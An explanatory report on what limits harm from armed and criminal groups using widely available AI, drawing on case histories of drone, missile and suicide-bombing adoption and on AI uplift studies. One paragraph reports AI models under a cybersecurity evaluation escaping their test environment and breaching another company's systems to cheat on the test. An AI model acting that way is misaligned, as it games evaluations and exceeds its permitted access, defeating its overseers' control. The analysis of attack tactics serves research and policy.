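# What limits the harm that armed and criminal groups can do with widely available frontier AI

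## What it means for AI to spread, and why access is not yet harm

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many tasks, such as writing text and software, producing images, translating, and answering technical questions. A handful of companies build the most capable ones. Models of similar ability become available to nearly everyone else some months later, including insurgents, terrorists, drug cartels and online fraudsters. How much harm these people can do with them is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about weapons and tools, which terrorism researchers had studied for years before chatbots existed.

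"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change. OpenAI's GPT-5 was frontier AI when it came out in August 2025. By that December, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that anyone could download and that beat GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to everyone else. Downloadable models now trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

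Frontier systems remain expensive to build even as AI spreads. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, put the cost of one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten firms in the United States that produce them. A lagging actor is anyone who cannot build such a system and gets a given capability later than the leaders. Ransomware gangs and the hospitals they extort are both lagging actors.

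The lagging actors of concern are mostly armed groups, meaning organizations outside the state that use violence, such as insurgencies, terrorist groups and a cartel's gunmen. They also include online criminals, who need not use violence, and lone attackers, who have no organization. States matter as sponsors that equip such groups, as suppliers whose technology ends up with them, and as defenders. The groups differ widely in organization, money and expertise. Zhang's scale of organization runs from one to four people doing everything themselves up to institutions of a hundred or more members that keep their knowledge when individuals leave, and his scale of money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. A group that ranks low on one scale need not rank low on the others. A small cell of extremists, for example, may have little money and no facilities but plenty of expertise and time.

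### Four ways to get hold of it

The simplest way to use frontier AI is through a public chatbot. This requires almost nothing of the user, but the company that runs the chatbot can watch for misuse and close the account. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs. The attacker therefore depends on a provider who can cut the connection.

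Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it without depending on the developer or being supervised by it. Its safeguards are easier to remove than those of a closed model, and once copies are in circulation nobody can recall them all. Running one's own model takes moderately more skill than typing questions into somebody else's, and ranks one step higher on Zhang's scale of technical sophistication.

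Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks from other criminals on underground marketplaces, according to Bengio and colleagues. This lets one capable programmer supply customers who could not have built the tools themselves.

The last route is a gift from a sponsor. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, describes a case from Libya in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government used a Turkish-made drone that could fly and pick out targets autonomously. The UN report on the episode leaves unclear whether the drone ever fired autonomously, and Kreps concedes that the user was not strictly a non-state group. Turkey also sent soldiers and intelligence. Unlike a download, a sponsor can provide people who know how to use the technology.

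### The claim, and the objection to it

The Libyan case is part of a larger argument that Kreps made in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. She wrote that until recently only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could use AI-enabled drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns, and that cheap off-the-shelf AI was ending this monopoly. She contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require vast sums, scarce resources and specialist science, and whose technology states guard. AI requires far less capital and keeps getting cheaper, and companies and universities develop most of it with civilian uses in mind. She concludes that AI will spread, and that groups outside the state can then use it to make up for their lack of resources and expertise.

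The first half of that claim has held up very well. The second half is harder to judge, and Kreps's own cases offer mixed evidence. In November 2021, a drone carrying explosives struck the home of Iraq's prime minister, injuring seven security officers but leaving him unharmed. Hamas tried to attack targets in Israel with explosive underwater drones, which the Israeli navy appears to have destroyed. The drones still had some effect, since Israel took a natural gas rig offline partly because such weapons are difficult to defend against.

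Possessing a technology is different from being able to use it effectively. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how five violent groups learned, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued that the threat from a group depends on what it can do successfully, and that many groups intend far more than they will ever manage. In the late 1990s, for instance, state sponsors gave the Lebanese group Hizballah sophisticated antitank missiles and training in how to use them. The training followed the doctrine of regular armies, whose large units can defend themselves against a counterattack. Hizballah's small teams could not, so the group had to work out its own tactics before it could use the missiles effectively. This process, called absorption, turns a technology that a group can obtain into one it can use reliably in operations. A failed attempt at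 absorption, the RAND researchers point out, may leave a group less dangerous than before, because it ties up people and money that the group could have spent on methods it had already mastered.

For example, someone who inherits a forty-foot sailing yacht owns a boat that can cross an ocean, but crossing one also takes seamanship, a crew that gets along, money for moorings and spare parts, and decent weather. A chatbot could teach the heir a lot about navigation and help with the budget, but the heir would still need a crew.

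Possession of AI can still lead to harm. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) observe in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* that terrorists often bungle a new technology and then master it quickly. The objection that access is not yet harm is best read as a reason to expect delay, added cost and some groups giving up or failing, but a determined group may still become competent.

### From access to harm

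To do harm with a tool, a group needs, in rough order, a motive, access to the tool, skill, organization, and money and materials. It must then carry out the act and get past the defenders. The Provisional IRA's use of mortars, whose development RAND traced, involved all of these.

The group needed a new weapon because the defenders had strengthened their bases and police stations in Northern Ireland until its preferred weapons no longer worked. Military reference books reportedly gave it enough information to begin, but its members lacked skill. Early shells flew far off course, sometimes into residential areas and schools, others failed to explode, and some of the weapons killed the members firing them. The group overcame these problems through organization. Its engineers watched how each design performed and corrected the next, certain cells became specialists, and the knowledge spread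 through the membership. The materials were modest, but the group needed workshops and safe houses, especially because it had poor connections to the international arms market. It also had to change its tactics further to carry out attacks without losing the attackers. The group eventually got past the defenders, striking Downing Street and Heathrow Airport and killing nine officers in an attack on the police station at Newry.

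A modern chatbot would plausibly have replaced the reference books and shortened the engineers' trial and error, but it probably could not have supplied the workshops or the volunteers.

The order is only for convenience, since money can buy skill, and a new tool may give people ideas, in which case access comes before motive. Other writers divide the path differently. Dass's model of terrorist innovation, as summarized in Small Wars Journal (2026), includes a group's goals, leadership, ideology and technical capacity, along with outside factors such as knowledge from elsewhere and external support. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) quantifies the path using the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage when an attack succeeds. Access is one of several conditions in all these accounts.

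An actor's bottleneck is the requirement that holds it back even when it meets all the others. For example, a fraud gang that can produce many persuasive messages but has only a few bank accounts to receive the money will not get much richer from better messages. How much AI helps a group therefore depends a great deal on whether it eases the bottleneck or improves something the group could already do. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect AI's effects on terrorism to be similarly uneven. They think AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but they are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical barriers to carrying them out remain.

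### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better an actor does with AI than with the next best source of help. Nearly all real groups already have search engines and manuals, and some have a veteran who trains recruits. Alarm about a chatbot that explains something dangerous often rests on an unstated comparison with knowing nothing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that novices manage some task one time in ten unaided, four times in ten with a search engine and five times in ten with a chatbot. The uplift is the difference between the last two, or one more success in every ten attempts. It may be zero for novices who already have a good human instructor.

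Under Amazon's safety framework, a model crosses the danger threshold if it gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" towards a weapon of mass destruction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and objects, fairly, that it never defines how much uplift is material. The word "uplift" causes enough confusion that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative.

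How much harm AI appears to add can depend on what it is compared with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares cybercriminals who have AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. It distinguishes three effects: a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger, better-defended victims. A developer about to publish a model may ask a narrower question, which is what this model adds to those already in circulation. Both questions are reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues warn that under the second, each release in a series can look acceptable on its own while the small increases in risk compound into a large one.

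What the testers measure matters just as much. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. Knowledge tasks, however, are quite different from laboratory work. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares two further results in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. This shows that better performance on written tasks doesn't establish better performance in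 the laboratory, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and current ones are a good deal stronger, so the null result may not hold today.

### How far an actor still has to go

Musheno describes this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The ladder is whatever helps the actor reach that point, such as expertise, money, materials, personnel, authority or a distribution network. Actors usually have some of these already. AI adds rungs by explaining, writing code, planning and troubleshooting, but it cannot add every rung. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply the centrifuges.

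The same model therefore helps different people in different ways. A novice has few of the capabilities needed to cause serious harm, so AI can add many and still leave the person far short of being able to do it. An expert needs less explanation and gains mostly speed and help with troubleshooting, but may lack suitable premises or materials. An equipped organization already has much of what AI cannot provide, and may be missing only one capability. CSIS gives a benign example of AI helping a well-equipped group. Researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that were viable. The work required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening.

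The actors who gain the most from a model in tests may therefore not be the ones whose gains add the most danger. A test on students can show a large gain that still leaves all of them unable to carry out an attack, and can miss a small gain that would enable a well-supplied group to do so. CSIS wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can each do with and without a model. Developers are not yet close to this. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that the start-up Magic defined its hypothetical cyberattacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Nvidia and Cohere described no attacker.

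When an operation takes place entirely on computers, AI itself can carry out most of the steps between access and harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved from system to system without direction from a human attacker.

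## How armed groups absorbed drones

Drones are the best-documented recent case of an advanced technology reaching armed groups. Two careful scholars also made a prediction about them early enough for us to check it against later events.

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2016) disputed the common view that drones would spread quickly and upset the military balance. It argued that designing and building an advanced drone takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using one in war takes a supporting organization and infrastructure. It tested these claims against surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target to crash into. It found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

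The Gillis wrote in The Diplomat that counting a country's drones without their support systems is like counting trains in the early twentieth century without looking at the railways. France spent about fifteen years trying to build a long-range surveillance drone before deciding in 2013 to buy the American Reaper. Iraq's air force, which others had cited as evidence that armed drones were spreading, killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake in its first drone strike. Terrorists and insurgents could make do with simpler aircraft, but the Gillis argued that mortars and car bombs would serve such groups much more cheaply.

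The forecast was mostly right about armed groups and large military drones. An aircraft like the Reaper needs satellite links, a runway and maintenance crews, and no insurgency has put all that together on its own. The forecast was less accurate about weaker states. It described Turkey as unable to build its own version of a twenty-year-old American design, yet *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that African governments have since spent millions of dollars on Turkish armed drones. Those governments could buy the drones without solving the industrial problem of building them, because Turkey had already solved it.

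The prediction failed for small drones for a similar reason. The consumer electronics industry had already designed, tested and manufactured them, and it sold them with a battery and a phone app. A quadcopter can take off from a courtyard, and its software holds it steady when the pilot lets go of the controls, so a beginner can fly one the same day. An armed group still had to add a weapon and fit the aircraft into the way it fought, which took organization, but far less than running an air force.

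### Groups with a state behind them

Hizballah learned about drones from Israel's use of them against it. In 1997 it reportedly intercepted unencrypted video from Israeli drones and used it to ambush a naval commando unit, killing 12 soldiers. Iran then supplied the group with aircraft and technology. In 2004 Hizballah flew a drone over northern Israel for at most half an hour, and during the 2006 war it sent at least three more, all of which Israel shot down. For years these flights brought the group mainly publicity. In October 2024, two decades after the first flight, a Hizballah drone reached an army training base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers.

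Hamas had more setbacks. Its members were discussing explosive model aircraft by 2003, and six reportedly died building one in 2004. In the 2014 war, Hamas flew at least two drones, apparently of an Iranian type, into Israel, which shot them down. In 2016 assassins, widely assumed to be Israeli, killed the engineer who led the programme. On 7 October 2023, Hamas launched 35 loitering munitions named after him, but small commercial drones probably mattered more that day. They dropped explosives on the cameras, watchtowers and communications equipment along the Gaza border, and the Israeli army was slow to understand what was happening.

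The Houthis in Yemen went furthest in adopting drones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave them designs, technical help and training, and they bought further components on the world market. They began with short-range attacks in Yemen and southern Saudi Arabia, and by 2018 they had drones with an estimated range of 1,500 kilometres. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv.

The Gillis' theory fits the histories of all three groups fairly well. Each group had territory, engineers and years to practise, and Iran provided most of the industrial capacity.

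### Islamic State

Islamic State had no such patron. It began using commercial drones in 2014 for scouting and filming, for instance before it captured Tabqa air base in Syria that August. By 2016 it was dropping small munitions from them. In between, it built an organization that, according to *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026), had a specialized drone unit under the group's committee for military manufacturing, recruits with backgrounds in science and engineering, and a purchasing network that used front companies across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Holding cities also gave the group workshops and a place to experiment undisturbed.

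The programme peaked during the battle for Mosul. In May 2017 General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day some months earlier when 70 drones had flown, up to twelve of them overhead at once. He said the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. Iraqi forces retook the city that July, and the group lost its workshops along with its territory.

The drones in Mosul also made mortars and car bombs more accurate, which the Gillis' comparison of drones with those weapons had left out. Drone pilots guided suicide drivers through the streets and corrected mortar fire as it fell, so the group did not need to choose between drones and its older weapons.

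### Mexico, and the trouble with counting

Mexican cartels were using drones for smuggling by about 2010. In October 2017, police found one of the first armed drones, a quadcopter carrying an improvised explosive, during a traffic stop, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022.

The usual figure for drone attacks in Mexico in 2023 is 260, or "over 260" in Small Wars Journal's *Importing Warfare* (2026). It covers only part of the year, though it is often treated as a full-year total. CBS News (2023) reported it that August as the count so far, and a late-August document from Mexico's lower house of congress, Cámara de Diputados (2023), gives the same number, along with a total of 605 attacks since 2020. CSIS assigns the 260 to the first half of the year. Depending on which period is right, the same pace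 would have produced between 415 and 520 attacks over the full year. The true number is probably higher, since residents of parts of Michoacán state described drone bombings as nearly daily.

*Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, a September 2026 CNN report by Amaya, cites about 670 armed-drone events across the region since 2018. The figure comes from ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence worldwide. More than 72 percent of the events took place between January 2025 and late August 2026. That leaves fewer than 190 for the whole region before 2025, although Mexico's ministry alone had counted 605 by August 2023. In Colombia, too, ACLED's counts are lower than the government's. ACLED recorded 38 attacks there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333, according to The Guardian. Both counts rise steeply, so the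 growth is hardly in doubt, but the rate depends on which count is used.

The cartels buy their drones online. Some of the people who teach them to arm drones are former Colombian soldiers, whom Mexican groups have sought out, according to research that Amaya cites. Each attack seems to have done little harm at first. Mexico's defence ministry reported that improvised explosives wounded 42 soldiers, police and suspects in the first seven and a half months of 2023, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*. Even if drones had caused all of those injuries, that would be about one injury for every six drone attacks, although the figure excludes civilians and deaths. In 2024 the army acknowledged that drone bombs had killed some of its soldiers. The worst case in the region came in Colombia in 2025, when traffickers used a drone to bring down a police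 helicopter that was clearing coca, killing all 12 officers on board, by the count in Ginn and Goodwin's *Crime by Drone* (2025).

The Gillis remark about cheaper weapons holds up better in Mexico than one might expect. The defence secretary said in 2024 that the army still encountered far more roadside bombs than drone bombs, according to Fox News' *Cartels using drones to smuggle drugs across border, former DEA official warns*. Car bombs are also becoming more common. Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026) reports that the state of Zacatecas had recorded 23 attacks with explosives by early September 2026, six of them with cars or motorcycles. One of the six, a car bomb outside a police station, injured 11 people and damaged more than 60 homes, which few small drones could do.

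The drones are good at frightening people, and a group that wants to empty a village doesn't need them to be very precise. *Importing Warfare* estimates that over 60 percent of cartel drone attacks are aimed directly at civilians. CSIS thinks drone attacks probably played a considerable part in driving more than 54,000 people from their homes in the Catatumbo region of Colombia.

It is unclear how advanced the cartels' drones have become. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no case of organized crime in the region using "kamikaze" drones, which fly into their target and explode. *Importing Warfare*, however, describes growing cartel use of them, and Ginn and Goodwin report that drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, a recent innovation from the war in Ukraine, have reached Mexican criminals. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because cartels could have a few such drones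 without there being any confirmed attacks.

### Myanmar

The resistance groups that took up arms after Myanmar's 2021 coup adapted cheap commercial drones and built simple fixed-wing ones in workshops, without a patron like Iran or the income of a cartel. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes their speed to commercial components, openly available knowledge, improvised production and informal networks through which the groups taught one another.

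*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the drones as a key element in battlefield successes that were unprecedented for the resistance, because they let lightly armed fighters attack fortified bases and supply lines. The rebels took a good deal of territory while they had the advantage. With Chinese and Russian support, the army then worked drones into its own operations and deployed countermeasures, and within about a year it had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it. *Drone usage by militant groups* (Rossiter, 2018) had predicted this kind of back-and-forth between drones and countermeasures.

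### Lake Chad and the Sahel

The most detailed account of how a group builds up a drone force comes from West Africa. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analysed 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, dropped explosives on a militia camp in central Mali. JNIM became the region's most frequent user of drones and by mid-2025 was operating them across several borders. Its drone use has not advanced since then. It mostly drops explosives from drones that return and fly again, so it can attack often without using up its stock.

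The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist force in northern Mali, started ten months later and progressed faster. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack required 18 pilots, a wider team of about 54 people, roughly 8,600 hours of training and some 180 practice drones. They based this on Ukrainian training data, adjusted for heat, dust and supply problems. The estimates could be far off, but even half those numbers would amount to a serious military programme. Preparation may have begun as early as July 2024, when the group was making its first basic drone attacks. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. The second wave got past it, but satellite images taken the next day showed no major visible damage.

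Islamic State's West African branch, which fights around Lake Chad, is believed to have begun experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023. Dass reports that Islamic State's central leadership sent the branch 13 trainers from the Middle East in late 2024. According to Lawfare, the branch carried out its first armed drone attack that December, using four modified drones. In October 2025 it launched four simultaneous assaults on Nigerian positions, supported by armed drones. Solano reports that five soldiers died and a base was burned, and that 50 attackers were killed before the rest withdrew. The branch's drone campaign is still small. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026), published in March, reports that ACLED had recorded ten drone attacks by the branch.

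Drone specialists from Lake Chad then went to help Islamic State's branch in the Sahel, which attacked the main military airfield in Niger's capital in January 2026. Men on motorcycles, using drones, damaged at least three hangars and burned a helicopter. Sources disagree on whether the drones struck anything or only scouted for the attackers.

That uncertainty affects most of the region's death tolls. A JNIM attack on a Malian base at Boulikessi killed more than 100 soldiers. Solano lists it among drone attacks, but fighters on the ground usually cause tolls of that size. In a simulation by Lyammouri and Milnes, giving soldiers portable anti-drone devices barely reduced casualties in combined assaults, because the ground force finished the attack whether or not its drone survived. They also note that the region's most advanced drone attacks often did minimal damage.

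Lyammouri and Milnes judge that these groups are now probably limited by the number of drones they have rather than by what they can do with them. The groups have demonstrated every advanced tactic but use none of them at volume. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and approaching that scale takes a mobilized industry or a state sponsor. The Gillis' industrial constraint therefore still applies in a different form, because anyone can get a drone but for the most part only states can get thousands a month. Defenders have made little use of this advantage, since they used anti-drone systems in only ten of the 245 cases.

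### Which groups adopt drones

By December 2025, ACLED had recorded 469 non-state armed groups that had used a drone in an attack at least once in the previous five years. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 58 of them did so for the first time that year, and that such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries. A group is counted even if it has dropped only one grenade from a drone, so the total is a much better measure of access to drones than of how fully groups have absorbed them.

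*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (Chávez and Swed, 2024) compares armed groups that adopted drones with those that didn't, using data on 998 groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other armed groups were the best predictor of having a drone programme. Iranian sponsorship was also a significant factor, though earlier writers had treated it as almost the whole explanation. Drug traffickers and groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to pursue drones.

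The result is a correlation, and causation might partly run the other way, since allies prefer partners who are already competent. The data stop before the surge in Mexico, the war in Myanmar and the first drone attack in the Sahel, but those later cases mostly fit the finding. In the Sahel and around Lake Chad, according to Lyammouri and Milnes, the lag between one group adopting a capability and the next group doing so has shrunk to as little as two months.

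In Dass's model of terrorist innovation, whether a group adopts a new technology might depend on its goals, leadership, ideology, technical capability and access to hardware, which in turn depends on money and territory. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen shows how much a leader can matter. It took up drones in 2023 under Khaled Batarfi, who wanted to improve the group's image as it declined, and the Houthis helped it obtain them. Ideology seems to have mattered least, since drones did not set off the kind of religious debates that jihadists have had about weapons of mass destruction.

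Dass lists three enablers outside the group: technological developments elsewhere in the world, the transfer of knowledge, and adversity, such as a stronger enemy or a shortage of weapons. He considers the transfer of knowledge the most important, which agrees with Chávez and Swed. But nearly all his cases are groups that succeeded, and most armed groups face a stronger enemy and a shortage of weapons without developing a drone unit. His model is therefore more useful as a list of what to look for than for predicting which groups will adopt drones next.

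### How the know-how moved

People carried much of the drone expertise from group to group. Islamic State's trainers did this, as did the Houthis, who have passed weapons and expertise to al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda in Yemen despite deep religious differences. In 2024 authorities in Puntland, in northern Somalia, intercepted five armed drones on their way from Yemen.

A joint Ukrainian and Mexican investigation reportedly found that several men with cartel links had enlisted in Ukraine's International Legion to gain experience with armed drones, and it found signs that Colombian insurgents had done the same, according to War on the Rocks. *Importing Warfare* describes one of these men, a Mexican with suspected ties to the Zetas cartel, who entered Ukraine on false Salvadoran papers in March 2024 and completed a drone course in Lviv. Kempkey and colleagues note that drone attacks in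 Mexico were already multiplying before these reports, so training in Ukraine can't have started the trend, though it may be improving the pilots' skills.

Video is the easiest way for knowledge about drones to spread. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes online communities in which combat footage, tactical analysis and technical expertise from Ukraine circulate far beyond the front. Footage shows a group what is possible and roughly how others do it. The groups that progressed fastest generally had more than footage. Islamic State had already shown its drones publicly in propaganda videos, but it still sent 13 men to Lake Chad.

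Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive that toppled the Syrian government in December 2024, had its own drone brigade before it received outside help. One of the brigade's commanders told The Guardian that production had begun in 2019. Dass credits the brigade with more than ten years of research and training, which is longer than the group had existed under that name and presumably includes its predecessors. According to David Ignatius in The Washington Post, Ukrainian intelligence sent the group about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators a few weeks before the government fell. His Western sources thought this help had played only a modest part. The group already had workshops, pilots and a plan when the drones arrived, and a group with none of these would probably have left them unused.

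### Shoulder-fired missiles

Armed groups have absorbed drones, but they mostly failed to absorb anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry and fire, even though large numbers of these escaped government control. In the 1980s the CIA supplied more than 2,000 American Stinger missiles to Afghan rebels, and about 600 were still missing in the mid-1990s. Libya's government had acquired about 20,000 older missiles, by American estimates, before it lost control of its depots in 2011. Nobody knows how many left the country, but UN investigators traced some to Mali, Chad, Tunisia and Lebanon.

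Many officials expected a wave of attacks on airliners with shoulder-fired missiles. The State Department counts about 40 civilian aircraft hit and more than 800 people killed since the 1970s. That is a small number of aircraft relative to the number of missiles in circulation, and most of the attacks took place in war zones. Al-Qaeda fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in 2002, and both missed. Armed groups have had more success against military helicopters, as in Egypt's Sinai in 2014.

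Several things kept the rest of the missiles from being useful. The missiles and their batteries deteriorate, especially in heat, and replacements are not sold commercially. Crews need practice, but every practice shot uses up a missile, so armies train on simulators that insurgents rarely have. Governments also bought back or destroyed thousands of missiles. Written instructions did not make up for these problems. In 2013 Associated Press reporters found a manual for one such missile among papers that al-Qaeda's North African branch had left behind in Timbuktu, but no campaign against aircraft followed. The Afghan rebels, by contrast, had Pakistani officers to train them and a steady supply of missiles, and their first Stinger crews shot down three helicopters in one day in September 1986.

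Unlike anti-aircraft missiles, small drones are easy to practice with and replace. A pilot can fly one every day, watch the recording, and order another after a crash. The civilian market keeps improving the drones and supplying replacement parts. If the estimates for Gao are right, the Azawad Liberation Front used up about ten practice drones per pilot, and no insurgent group could afford to train with anti-aircraft missiles that way.

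### AI on the drone itself

Software already balances a consumer quadcopter, so the pilot doesn't need that skill. The fast drones that became common in Ukraine require skilled pilots again. Their pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer by hand, often towards a moving target. Jamming or low altitude can break the radio link just before the drone reaches it. The estimate for Gao works out at nearly 480 hours of training per pilot.

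Autonomous guidance mainly replaces this last part. The pilot chooses a target, and software recognizes it, follows it and completes the flight, with or without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. For groups whose main shortage is drones, needing fewer aircraft might matter even more than needing less training, because a stock of 25 could hit several times as many targets.

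Someone still has to find the target, prepare the drone, get it within range and repair the ones that come back. Ginn and Goodwin, who consulted serving Ukrainian drone pilots about what criminals could do with the technology, concluded that human expertise and organization remain central to using it. They named engineers, workshop operators and parts suppliers as well as pilots. Hiring gunmen to kill someone is often still cheaper than using a drone. They think AI targeting would currently put a criminal at a disadvantage because it costs more, is unreliable and requires software that is hard to obtain, although all three obstacles are shrinking.

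There is little public evidence so far of armed groups using their own autonomous drones. People piloted the drones at Gao, and although many reports called that attack a swarm, the drones did not coordinate with one another, as the strict military definition requires. *Importing Warfare* asserts that AI "quickly flattens the learning curve for new drone pilots" but gives no case of a cartel pilot who learned that way. Kempkey and colleagues find that armed groups have so far acquired human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

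Armed groups may not need very good AI, however. An army that wants to avoid killing civilians and its own soldiers needs software that can reliably tell a tank from a tractor. A group willing to hit any vehicle on a road, or any house in a village, can use a weaker and older model. For such a group, the capability lag is much shorter than it looks, or has already passed. Models that recognize vehicles and people in video have been free to download for years and are small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer. The high share of cartel attacks that target civilians suggests that some groups would accept such indiscriminate targeting.

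The argument applies best to groups that want to terrorize a population and have drones to spare. A drone that picks the wrong target is wasted, which matters to a group with only a few dozen. Many armed groups also fight rivals at close quarters, with similar trucks and no uniforms, so a model that can't tell people apart would endanger their own men.

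## Organization: changing how a group works, and keeping it secret

In the mid-1990s Osama bin Laden wanted al-Qaeda to carry out a major attack of its own, after years of financing and training other attackers. The group had money, weapons and committed members but lacked the know-how. He sent several senior commanders and operatives to Hizballah, which had made its name with suicide attacks in the early 1980s, and reportedly told them to study its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. The two groups disagreed about theology, and Hizballah had not carried out a suicide attack in years, but the men came back with the methods al-Qaeda used against the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998.

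Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), uses this episode to introduce adoption capacity theory. He argues that adopting any innovation takes some money, which he calls financial intensity, and some reorganization. His term for the ability to reorganize is organizational capital, which covers everything about how a force fights apart from its equipment, such as doctrine, education and training. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing routines should spread to almost everyone. One that is expensive but familiar should reach rich organizations first. If an innovation is cheap but disrupts how an organization works, wealth helps very little, and long success with the old methods can be a handicap. Horowitz took this last idea from business research on disk drives and semiconductors, where leading firms kept improving their existing products but did badly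 when a new one required different routines.

### Suicide bombing as a test

Suicide bombing is a good test of the theory because it requires little money. Horowitz cites an often-repeated figure of $150 for the hardware. The organizational demands are much heavier. Armed groups had traditionally taught their members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, skills a suicide attacker doesn't need. To adopt suicide bombing, they had to find people willing to kill themselves, keep them willing until the attack, and accept that they would lose a member in every successful attack.

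Groups reorganized for suicide attacks in different ways. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who used such attacks mostly against well-defended targets, gave their best recruits special training and picked attackers from the resulting elite unit. Hamas first used trained members, then switched to outside sympathizers and gave them brief, mostly ideological preparation, so it no longer lost experienced members in the attacks.

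The Provisional IRA never adopted suicide bombing. It judged its operations partly by whether its volunteers survived them, so adopting the tactic would have required it to change its idea of success. It did force some people to drive car bombs by threatening their families, but Horowitz doesn't count this as adoption because the drivers were not members. Fatah, for decades the leading Palestinian faction, was expert in hijackings and armed assaults. It took up suicide bombing only during the uprising that began in 2000, well after Hamas, and did so through a newly created brigade.

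For the statistical test, Horowitz started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person, to exclude groups that barely existed. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. Hardly any data existed for measuring organizational capital directly, for example by how much a group experimented, so he used the group's age instead. He reasoned that older groups have more layers of command and more people whose standing depends on the old way of fighting.

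Older groups were indeed less likely to have adopted the tactic. Among religious groups, almost all of them Islamic, Horowitz estimated that the probability of adoption fell from 50 to 60 percent in the first five years to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. Among other groups, it never exceeded 7.5 percent in the early years, and age made no statistically significant difference. Groups with a strong link to al-Qaeda were also more likely to adopt the tactic. Nearly every adopter had some connection to an earlier one, mostly through Hizballah or al-Qaeda. In 1992, for instance, Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon, where Hizballah apparently trained some of them.

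### What Gilli and Gilli found wrong with it

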